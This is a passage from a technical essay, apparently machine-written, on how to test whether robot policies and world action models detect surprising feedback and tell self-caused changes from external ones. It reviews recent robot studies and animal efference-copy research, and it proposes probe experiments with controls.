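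Another is a shift in the network's hidden state. If that state contains a record of the policy's commands, changing the record will shift the state. The tester could train a linear probe to read the mismatch between the command $a$ and the observed movement $d$. The better target is the size of the mismatch, $|a - d|$, with the same controls as in the block example. If the hidden state holds $a$ and $d$ as two separate numbers, a linear probe can read the signed mismatch, $a - d$, by subtracting one from the other, even if the network never compares them. It can't read the size this way, because no weighted sum of $a$ and $d$ gives the sizes in the four cases of the earlier table, which are 0, 2, 0 and 2.

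The third measure is the next command. After the gripper has moved 3 cm of the intended 5, another 2 cm remain. A reactive policy will command 2 cm. A policy that compensates for the arm covering only 60% of the commanded distance should command about 3.3 cm. In the matched replay, where a 3 cm command produced a 3 cm movement, both policies should command 2 cm. A larger command only in the altered case would be strong evidence, because it would show that the policy detects the mismatch and uses it for control. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since a network could detect the mismatch without having learned a useful response to it.

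### Robots that compare predicted and observed futures

Several recent systems compare the future a policy generated with what actually happened, but most do so outside the policy.

In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a verifier to Motus, a WAM that generates future images and actions together. While the robot executes a chunk of 64 actions, the verifier receives the latest camera image, the images Motus predicted, the remaining actions and the instruction, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.5, the robot discards the remaining actions and plans again. On six tasks with a physical two-armed robot, the average success rate rose from 61.7% with fixed 64-action chunks to 75.0% with the verifier.

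They also tested what the verifier needs, on five hard simulated tasks with randomised scenes:

| Method | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full verifier | 76.4 |
| Verifier without predicted images | 71.6 |
| Verifier without the current image | 72.4 |
| Replan when predicted and real images differ (pixels) | 73.2 |
| Replan when predicted and real images differ (encodings) | 72.2 |
| No check, fixed 64-action chunks | 74.0 |

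Both simple rules based on raw prediction error did slightly worse than not checking at all. The verifier did better with the predicted images than without them, as expected if it relies on the comparison. But each figure comes from 500 runs, so a gap of 4.8 points is only about twice its standard error, and the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

The verifier, not the policy, learned this comparison. Wang and colleagues trained it separately to tell good plans from bad ones. Many of the bad examples were recorded actions they had corrupted, for instance by swapping actions or reversing the gripper command. Such a plan is bad even if the world has so far behaved as predicted, so low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the feedback was surprising.

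*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a similar system, built around a version of Fast-WAM that generates future images before inferring the actions. The system keeps the generated images and compares each with the camera image from the corresponding moment. If a separately trained verifier raises an alarm, a vision-language model receives both images and writes a short corrective instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle".

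Their comparison of failure detectors on LIBERO includes something close to a novelty control. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a failed episode above a successful one.

| Detector | Uses the predicted image | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned verifier | Yes | 0.992 |
| Pixel difference from the prediction | Yes | 0.956 |
| Difference between image encodings | Yes | 0.944 |
| Unusualness compared with successful episodes | No | 0.951 |
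| Failure classifier on the current image | No | 0.935 |

A detector that measured only how unusual the scene looked did as well as one that measured the raw difference between prediction and reality. The prediction error may therefore mostly reflect how unusual failed episodes look. The learned verifier did better, but Qin and colleagues also trained it on extra examples with disturbed robot actions and a label for each moment. A verifier with the same training but no predicted image would show how much the prediction contributes.

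At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the learned verifier caught 97.1% of failures and the unusualness detector 73.5%. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/34, so the test set probably contained 34 failures, which makes the gap about eight episodes. The effect on the robot's success rate was small, an increase from 97.85% to 98.10% on LIBERO (ten fewer failures in 4,000 runs) and from 72.60% to 72.98% on LIBERO-Plus.

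*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) compares predicted and actual sensory readings inside the policy. Its small recurrent network predicts image features and joint readings as well as the next action. At each step, the system measures how far the network's predictions over the last 40 steps were from the real readings, adjusts the network's internal variables ten times to reduce the error, and outputs an action from the adjusted state. The camera and joint readings affect the network only through this error, never as direct inputs. The network also has something like an efference copy, since its previous action and predicted joint readings feed into the part that predicts vision.

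Turning off the adjustment lowered average success on three sections of LIBERO from 86.1% to 77.3%. Observations reach this network only through prediction error, so turning off the adjustment also removed all sensory input. The 8.8-point drop therefore measures the effect of having any sensory input, not the specific effect of using prediction error. The robot still completed more than three quarters of the tasks without sensory input, so success on them depends little on detecting wrong feedback.

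Another of Sawada and Kasahara's results has the same problem. When they replaced the prediction pathway with direct observation input, success fell from 63.9% to 11.6%, and they attribute most of PredVLA's advantage over ordinary imitation to prediction. By their description, however, the version that scored 63.9% had no access to observations while running. The 52-point gap may therefore have more to do with how poorly the version with observations learned than with the benefits of predicting.

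They also retrained PredVLA without the efference copy. Success fell by 6.5, 11.8 and 3.3 points on the three sections, where scores typically varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs. In another test, they replaced a quarter of the joint readings with those from an unrelated episode, and success on one section fell by 49.7 points. Replacing half of the image features lowered success by less than five points on every section. The joint readings clearly influence what PredVLA does, but without a matched replay the test can't separate the effect of a mismatch with the robot's own action from the effect of wrong information about where the arm is. PredVLA would be a good subject for the full protocol, because a tester could keep the observations fixed and change only the action that feeds back into the network.

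In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) used a WAM that generates a video along with each action chunk. After the runs, they compared the predicted frames with the real ones over whole episodes on RoboTwin, using a standard measure of how different two images look. In randomised scenes, the robot succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the smallest prediction error and 27% of those with the largest. The link was already present in the first 100 steps, which makes it less likely that the error was larger only because failing episodes are harder to predict. The unfamiliar scenes could still have caused the prediction errors and the failures separately, by making the images harder to generate and the right action harder to choose.

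In ordinary scenes, the link between prediction error and failure was much weaker. The success rate stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the largest errors. Sidorov and colleagues reviewed 20 failures from these scenes and found that the model had correctly predicted the outcome in 19, including blocks stacked in the wrong order and an object dropped beside its target. A mismatch detector would have missed those 19 failures because events went as predicted. The policy carried out the actions despite predicting their outcomes accurately, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses these predictions to reject bad actions.

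| System | Source of the prediction | Where the comparison takes place | Effect on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The WAM, together with its actions | A separately trained verifier | Plans again |
| Qin and colleagues | The WAM, before its actions | A separately trained verifier | Receives a corrective instruction |
| Sawada and Kasahara | The policy | Inside the policy, by design | Updates its internal state and next action |
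| Sidorov and colleagues | The WAM, together with its actions | The researchers' later analysis | None |

### Why recovering from a push is not enough

Videos of robots recovering after someone pushes the arm don't by themselves show surprise, because a robot can recover without having predicted anything or registered the push. For example, the earlier rule moves the gripper to the cup and 3 cm beyond. If a push leaves the gripper 6 cm from the cup instead of 2 cm, the next command is 9 cm instead of 5 cm, and the robot recovers.

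*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) measured how much such disturbances reduced the performance of ten policies. The benchmark runs each case three times in simulation: once with no change, once with the change already in place when the robot begins the instruction, and once with the change introduced while the robot is moving. The push displaces the arm by 5 or 10 cm, and the slip makes a block the robot is carrying drop out of the gripper.

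When the simulator applied the disturbance, a push in mid-movement lowered success on the current instruction by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and a slip lowered it by 4.9. Across all cases, including those where the simulator couldn't apply the disturbance, the average drops were 4.2 and 1.6 points. OpenVLA-OFT, which planned each action anew in these tests, completed 58% of its instructions in the push cases, compared with 66% when there was no disturbance. Most recoveries therefore require only a response to the current image.

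The timing of the push made no detectable difference. Success was 0.3 points lower when the push came in mid-movement than when the arm started from a displaced position, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.8 points higher. Only the push in mid-movement contradicts a command the policy has just issued, but this result doesn't show that the contradiction has no effect, because the comparison isn't a replay control. A robot that is already moving may have less of the task left to do, which would raise success, and may still have old actions waiting, which would lower it. Together these could cancel out any effect of surprise. In the same benchmark, camera noise, new lighting and other visual changes reduced success by 5.4 points less when they arrived in mid-movement, and this advantage disappeared when Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction.

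Response speed is no better as a measure. When the simulator moved the target block, every policy turned towards the new position after a median of 0 to 16 steps, whether or not it went on to succeed. The time can be zero because the arm was already moving in that direction. Pakdamansavoji therefore warns that the figure is "not a measure of detection".

One experiment used changes in a robot's planned actions to detect disturbances. Every two steps, the system generated a new plan with a policy called FLOWER and compared the new plan's first five actions with those remaining in the old one. If the difference was larger than in 99% of undisturbed checks, the robot switched to the new plan. Changes to objects or to the robot had lowered FLOWER's success rate from 97.7% to 89.2%, and this method recovered 1.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Even a large recovery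 would not have been evidence of surprise, because the method compares two plans made from two images, and a reactive policy that makes no sensory predictions will also produce a different plan when shown a displaced gripper.

CALVIN-MAX could support a proper test with some additions. When Pakdamansavoji replayed runs unchanged, 283 of 293 were bit-for-bit identical, so a tester could reproduce the moments before a push exactly. The tester would also need a policy that has a record of its own commands. She would give it the images and joint readings from just after the push twice, once with the command it actually issued and once with a command that would have moved the arm to where the push left it. A reactive policy should choose the same next action both times.

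## Telling self-caused changes from external ones

A mismatch shows that feedback was unexpected, but not why. If a cup slides 5 cm after a push that should have moved it 3 cm, the table may be slippery, or a person may have nudged the cup. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950), von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed a way for an animal to separate self-caused input (reafference) from all other input (exafference).

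One of their examples was a fly's reflex to turn with its surroundings, which Fukutomi and Carlson describe in *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020). If the scene around the fly drifts to the right, the fly turns right as well, which keeps its view steady. When the fly turns left of its own accord, the scene also drifts right across its eyes, yet the reflex doesn't turn it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt suggested that the brain uses an efference copy to predict this drift and then subtracts the prediction:

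$$r = o - \hat{o}(a).$$

Here $o$ is the observed change, $\hat{o}(a)$ is the change predicted from the command $a$, and the remainder $r$ counts as external. For the cup, $r$ is 5 − 3 = 2 cm, which is attributed to the person or the slippery table.

Subtraction gives the right answer only if the robot's effect and the external effect add together, and effects on objects often don't. In the earlier block example, a gripper that moves from 0 to 3 pushes a block from 2 to 3. Suppose a person slides the block to 4 before the gripper arrives. The block has moved 2 units and the forward model predicted 1, so subtraction attributes half of the movement to the robot, although the person caused all of it. A fresh image taken just after the person's move would prevent the error, because the model would then predict no contact. A policy that receives one image per second might not get that image in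 time.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt supported their account by twisting a fly's head through 180 degrees, which reversed the drift it saw when it turned. The fly then circled continuously, though *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) reports that it moved fairly normally in the dark. They argued that the prediction now added to the drift instead of cancelling it, so the reflex kept turning the fly.

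However, a fly that predicts nothing could behave in the same way. As Heisenberg and Wolf recount in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (1979), the 1950 model already allowed feedback from the moving body to replace the efference copy, and a year later Mittelstaedt pointed out that neither was necessary. The fly could just add its own urge to turn to the reflex. Let $c$ be the turning speed that the urge alone would produce, $g$ the strength of the reflex and $\omega$ the fly's actual turning speed. In still surroundings, the reflex opposes the turn:

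$$\omega = c - g\omega, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \omega = \frac{c}{1+g}.$$

The fly turns, but more slowly than it would without the reflex. With the head twisted, the minus sign becomes a plus, and if $g$ is above 1 the turn keeps getting faster. In the dark, $g$ is zero and the fly turns at speed $c$. This model explains all three observations without a prediction.

In a better test, Heisenberg and Wolf glued a fruit fly to an instrument that measured its turning force and moved the surrounding pattern during the fly's brief attempts to turn. The fly ignored movement in the direction that a real turn would have produced, but responded strongly to movement in the opposite direction. If a reflex were simply added to the fly's urge to turn, the fly would have responded to both. Because the fly couldn't turn, most of the feedback from a real turn was missing, which favours an efference copy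 as the explanation.

### Robots that recognise their own movements

*A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency* (Lang, Schillaci and Hafner) applied the subtraction idea to the camera of Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot made 500 random arm movements in front of a blue screen while a network learned to predict the camera image. The robot then made 20 new movements, each once alone and once with something else, such as a human hand, moving in view. The prediction error was higher with the outside movement in all 20 trials, averaging 27.3 per pixel against 15.3. The difference was statistically significant in 18 trials, and in the other two the robot's arm blocked much of the view.

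Lang and colleagues also used predictions to produce a visual form of sensory attenuation, the weakening of self-caused sensations. A second network predicted which pixels the arm would cover, and the system replaced those pixels with the background it had previously seen there, so an object behind the arm could stay visible in the processed image. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) describes a similar experiment with sound, in which a robot attenuated the noise of its own motors. The attenuation was weaker when the robot stood still and listened to a simulated robot moving.

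The image experiment doesn't show that the network predicted the effects of commands. The network's inputs were the arm's previous joint angles and the measured change since then, which together give the arm's present position, so it only had to learn what the arm looks like in each position. A motionless ball in front of the blue screen would probably have raised the error as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

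In *Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020), a larger robot, TIAGo, waved its arm in front of a mirror. The system had no information about mirrors or the robot's appearance. It first learned, in about ten seconds, where a moving patch appeared in the image for each set of joint angles. At every step after that, it combined how closely the patch matched the predicted position with whether a separately trained classifier classified the visual motion as consistent with the arm's joint velocities. The robot classified the reflection as itself in all 100 runs, ten from each of ten positions.

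TIAGo never mistook a similar robot for itself, even though the other robot made the same movements. Each robot paused for a random time between waves, so the two were out of step and TIAGo had no stable relation to learn. TIAGo also rejected a person who tried to copy its movements. Lanillos and colleagues expect it would accept a perfectly synchronised robot as itself, but report no data for that case.

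Accepting such a twin would be reasonable if its movements had matched over many random pauses, because a chance match would be very unlikely. Two robots following the same fixed script could also stay in step, but either could reveal the coincidence by pausing at random, which is another reason to vary actions independently of the scene.

*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of the task, using a humanoid with 29 joints filmed by a fixed camera. Each frame contained the silhouettes of the robot and of a person or an identical robot. One encoder turned the robot's joint angles and heading into a vector, and another did the same for each silhouette. Training made the joint-angle vector match silhouettes from the same frame better than silhouettes from other frames. The silhouettes were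 not labeled, but only the robot's own varied reliably with its joint angles, so the network learned to select that one.

| Scene | Frames collected | Correct silhouette chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot and person, real | 25,667 | 99.69% |
| Two identical robots, simulated | 9,000 | 99.50% |

Two general-purpose vision-language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same scenes and joint angles and chose the right twin only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result with twins rules out appearance as an explanation. However, Chen and colleagues paired the twins' poses at random, so they rarely matched. If both robots held the same pose, the two silhouettes would fit the joint angles equally well. The system also normalises each silhouette's position and size, so it couldn't use location to tell the robots apart.

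### Body signals can replace motor commands

Chen and colleagues' system compares the current joint angles with the current image and never receives a motor command, so it would still pick out the right body if someone else were moving the robot's arm. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the sense of ownership (of being the one who undergoes an experience) from the sense of agency (of being the one who causes an action). Matching joint angles to a silhouette identifies the robot's body but doesn't establish whether the robot caused the movement.

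TIAGo's visual prediction also starts from joint angles, although its classifier uses joint velocities, as the system's commands do. Correlation between body signals and vision can therefore explain most of what these robots achieved. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2021) makes a similar argument about the brain, that a single cause, the self, best explains correlated signals from the body and the outside senses.

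Fukutomi and Carlson describe two ways physiologists separate commands from body signals. The first is to move an animal's eye for it, which produces feedback without a command. Some visual neurons in crayfish fell silent both when the animal moved its eye and when the experimenter did, so feedback alone was enough to silence them. The second is to block the movement, which leaves a command without feedback from movement. In crickets that couldn't walk, bursts of activity in a leg nerve still inhibited a neuron that detects air currents, so the command must have caused the inhibition. A robot tester could do the same by moving the arm while its motors are slack, or by locking the joints while the policy issues commands.

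Successful behaviour is even weaker evidence of a forward model. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, simulated a two-wheeled robot that had to approach a light while its own motors interfered with its light sensors. Each sensor's reading was

$$s' = \lambda\,\psi(m) + (1-\lambda)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the real light, $\psi(m)$ is the interference from motor output $m$, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The controller had access to $m$, so it could have predicted the interference and subtracted it. Artificial evolution instead tended to produce controllers that adjusted their movements to keep the interference manageable, and some of them relied on it.

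Experiments with infants raise the same problem. If a ribbon connects one limb of a five- or six-month-old to a mobile above the crib, the infant soon moves that limb more than the others. These infants also move more than a control group whose mobile moves just as often but independently of what the infants do, so the connected infants must be sensitive to the connection. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025), in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, describe an earlier "babybot" that reproduced the preference for the connected limb without making predictions, simply by repeating movements that had been followed by an effect. They suggest that a burst of movement after the ribbon comes off would be better evidence of prediction, but infants show this burst only sometimes.

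### A test with matched object motion

The robot studies concern the robot's own body, but a policy also has to handle objects that it may or may not have moved. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026), a theoretical proposal, suggests keeping the change at the sensor the same while varying what causes it. The remaining prediction error should be small when the agent caused the change and large when something external did.

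In a simulator, a tester can apply this idea by letting the policy push a cup 3 cm and recording the cup's position and tilt in every frame. She then restores the starting state and has the simulator move the cup along the same path while the arm does something else. After repeating this for many pushes, she trains a probe on the policy's internal activity to predict whether the policy or the simulator moved the cup, and tests it on new scenes. The cup's motion alone doesn't reveal the cause, because each path appears once with each cause.

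The probe could still succeed by using other cues:

| Shortcut | Why it works | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible contact | The gripper touches the cup only when the robot moves it | Have the robot push with a rod whose tip is behind a screen, and add cases where the gripper touches the cup but the cup moves in a direction the push can't explain |
| Arm pose | The arm reaches towards the cup only in real pushes | Replay the cup's path while the arm makes the same reach 2 cm above it |
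| Timing | The cup starts moving when the arm does | Start the replayed path in time with the arm, and add delayed effects, such as a button that releases a spring a second later |

Probes that receive only the joint readings, or only the times when the arm and cup start moving, would show how much each cue contributes.

The rod also allows a compact version of the test. The arm and the cup each move left or right, with all four combinations equally common. When the rod is attached to the cup, the cup moves the same way as the arm. When the rod is loose, the simulator moves the cup the opposite way. The screen hides whether the rod is attached, and neither direction alone shows what moved the cup. If the hidden state holds the two directions as separate numbers, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. A much higher score would suggest that the network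 itself had compared the directions, provided that an untrained copy scored lower.

A network could compare directions without predicting an effect, by learning that things moving together belong together, as TIAGo's system essentially did. To check for this, the tester could replace the rod with a lever on a visible pivot, so that the cup moves left when the arm moves right. A network that only detects shared motion would attribute the cup's movement to an outside cause, while one that can predict what a lever does would attribute it to the robot. The test is fair only if the policy has some experience of levers.

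In another variation, a second cup on the far side of the table slides right whenever the gripper does, though nothing connects them. If the probe's output changes to "robot", the activity it reads probably reflects correlation more than knowledge of what the arm can reach. The tester should keep these episodes out of the probe's training and use only a few, because after many synchronised movements a hidden connection would become the better explanation, as the ribbon is for the infant.

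No test can distinguish two causes that produce identical inputs to the network. If the simulator moved the cup exactly as a push would have, with the same images, joint readings and commands, the network's activity would also be the same.

To test whether the policy takes the cause of a change into account, the tester can bring two runs to the same final scene. In one, the robot commands a 3 cm push, but the cup is heavy, so the gripper and cup move only 2 cm. In the other, they move the full 3 cm, and then a person pushes both back by 1 cm. The cup is now 1 cm short of its mark in both runs. If the policy attributes the shortfall to the cup's weight, it should command about 1.5 cm, because the last push achieved two thirds of what it commanded. If it attributes the shortfall to the person, it should command 1 cm. A difference of this size would also be evidence for Butlin and colleagues'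 indicator.

OpenVLA can't pass either test because it receives only one image, and $\pi_{0.5}$ would need an added memory. The tests best suit policies that receive several past images along with joint readings or past commands, as many WAMs do.

### Measuring what the robot can control

A tester can measure which parts of a scene the robot can influence, rather than explaining a single event. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as covering both the effects of an agent's actions and the environment's own dynamics, and these measures are meant to separate the two.

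Transfer entropy is the information that a command $A$ provides about the next sensor reading $S$ beyond what the current reading already provides:

$$T_{A \to S} = I(S_{t+1}; A_t \mid S_t).$$

*Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes measurements on Puppy, a four-legged robot with a motor in each hip. When the motors received random commands, the strongest information flow ran from each motor to the angle of its own hip, with weaker flows to the knees and to the pressure sensors in the feet. Much of the robot's layout could therefore be recovered from the signals alone.

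When Puppy ran with a regular gait, the flows were larger and differed from one gait to another. Measurements taken during normal behaviour therefore depend on how the robot usually moves as well as on its body. They can also fail to detect control. On the rail described earlier, the command is always −0.5 times the position, so it adds no information once the position is known, and the transfer entropy is zero even though the command causes every movement. As with probes, the remedy is to add random variation to the commands.

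Work on exogenous state in reinforcement learning makes the division explicit. It splits the state into a part $c$ that actions can influence and an exogenous part $z$ that they can't:

$$p(c', z' \mid c, z, a) = p(c' \mid c, z, a)\; p(z' \mid z).$$

Traffic outside a window belongs to $z$, and the gripper belongs to $c$. A common way to find $c$ is to train a network to infer the action from the observations before and after it, since traffic doesn't help predict the action. But if the actions come from a policy, the first observation may already reveal the action. The network could then keep an exogenous signal, such as a lamp that signals when the robot should start, and discard what the action changed. Random actions remove this problem too.

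*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) isolates a hand's effect within a single scene. A video model predicts the scene once with the hand's motion hidden and once with it revealed. Small patches of unchanged background indicate that the camera is still, so the model doesn't treat the hand's movement as camera movement. The difference between the two predictions is the hand's estimated effect on the objects. This estimate is only as accurate as the model, whose predictions a tester could check with same-state branching.

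Transfer entropy and the exogenous split can establish that a robot is able to move cups, but not who moved the cup on a particular occasion. In a simulator, the tester can find out with same-state branching, by adding a run in which the arm stays still. In the block example, the block still moves 2 units in that run because the person slides it, so the robot contributed nothing. Same-state branching therefore gives correct labels for the matched-motion test even where subtraction fails.

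### Recent tests with externally moved objects

No published test of a VLA or WAM appears to measure whether the network attributes an object's movement to the right cause. In several recent studies, including CALVIN-MAX, discussed above, something other than the robot moves the objects, but these studies measure whether the robot completes its task.

*Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) introduces MoveBench, in which a simulated arm has to pick up a target that may slide steadily, accelerate, stop and start, wander at random or jump to a new place. Its ten environments use the same task, arm and scene and vary only the target's motion, which isolates the effect of that motion on success. But the robot causes none of these motions, so a policy could do well by treating every movement as external.

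*DynamicVLA* (2026) reports simulated success rates of 59.5% with unfamiliar appearances, 65.0% with unfamiliar motion and 26.5% with disturbances. It omits disturbance trials on a physical robot because disturbance strength and contact conditions could not be reproduced reliably. A matched-motion test on hardware would face the same difficulty. The low score shows that disturbances are hard for the policy, but the policy could identify their cause correctly and still fail to recover.

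The closest system is EM-WAM, a WAM that stores unexpected events in a separate memory (Gong, Barannikov and colleagues, 2026, *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models*). EM-WAM predicts an encoding of the next image and measures surprise as the size of the prediction error. If the surprise is unusually large, the system stores the image regions with the largest errors, and this memory influences later actions. The paper also introduces a benchmark of eight two-armed tasks with unexpected events, such as an object that moves or a button press that has no effect. EM-WAM succeeded in 58.8% of trials, 8.0 percentage points more than without this memory.

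The memory that Gong and colleagues call "exogenous" doesn't separate external events from self-caused ones. Each entry records what the region looked like, how surprising it was, where it was and how long ago the event happened. The prediction uses past observations but not the robot's chosen action, so an unusual movement by the robot could trigger an entry just as a person's interference could. The stored appearance might still reveal the cause, for example if it includes a human hand. The gain of 8.0 points shows that remembering surprising regions helps, but that could be true even if the network doesn't distinguish external events from self-caused ones.
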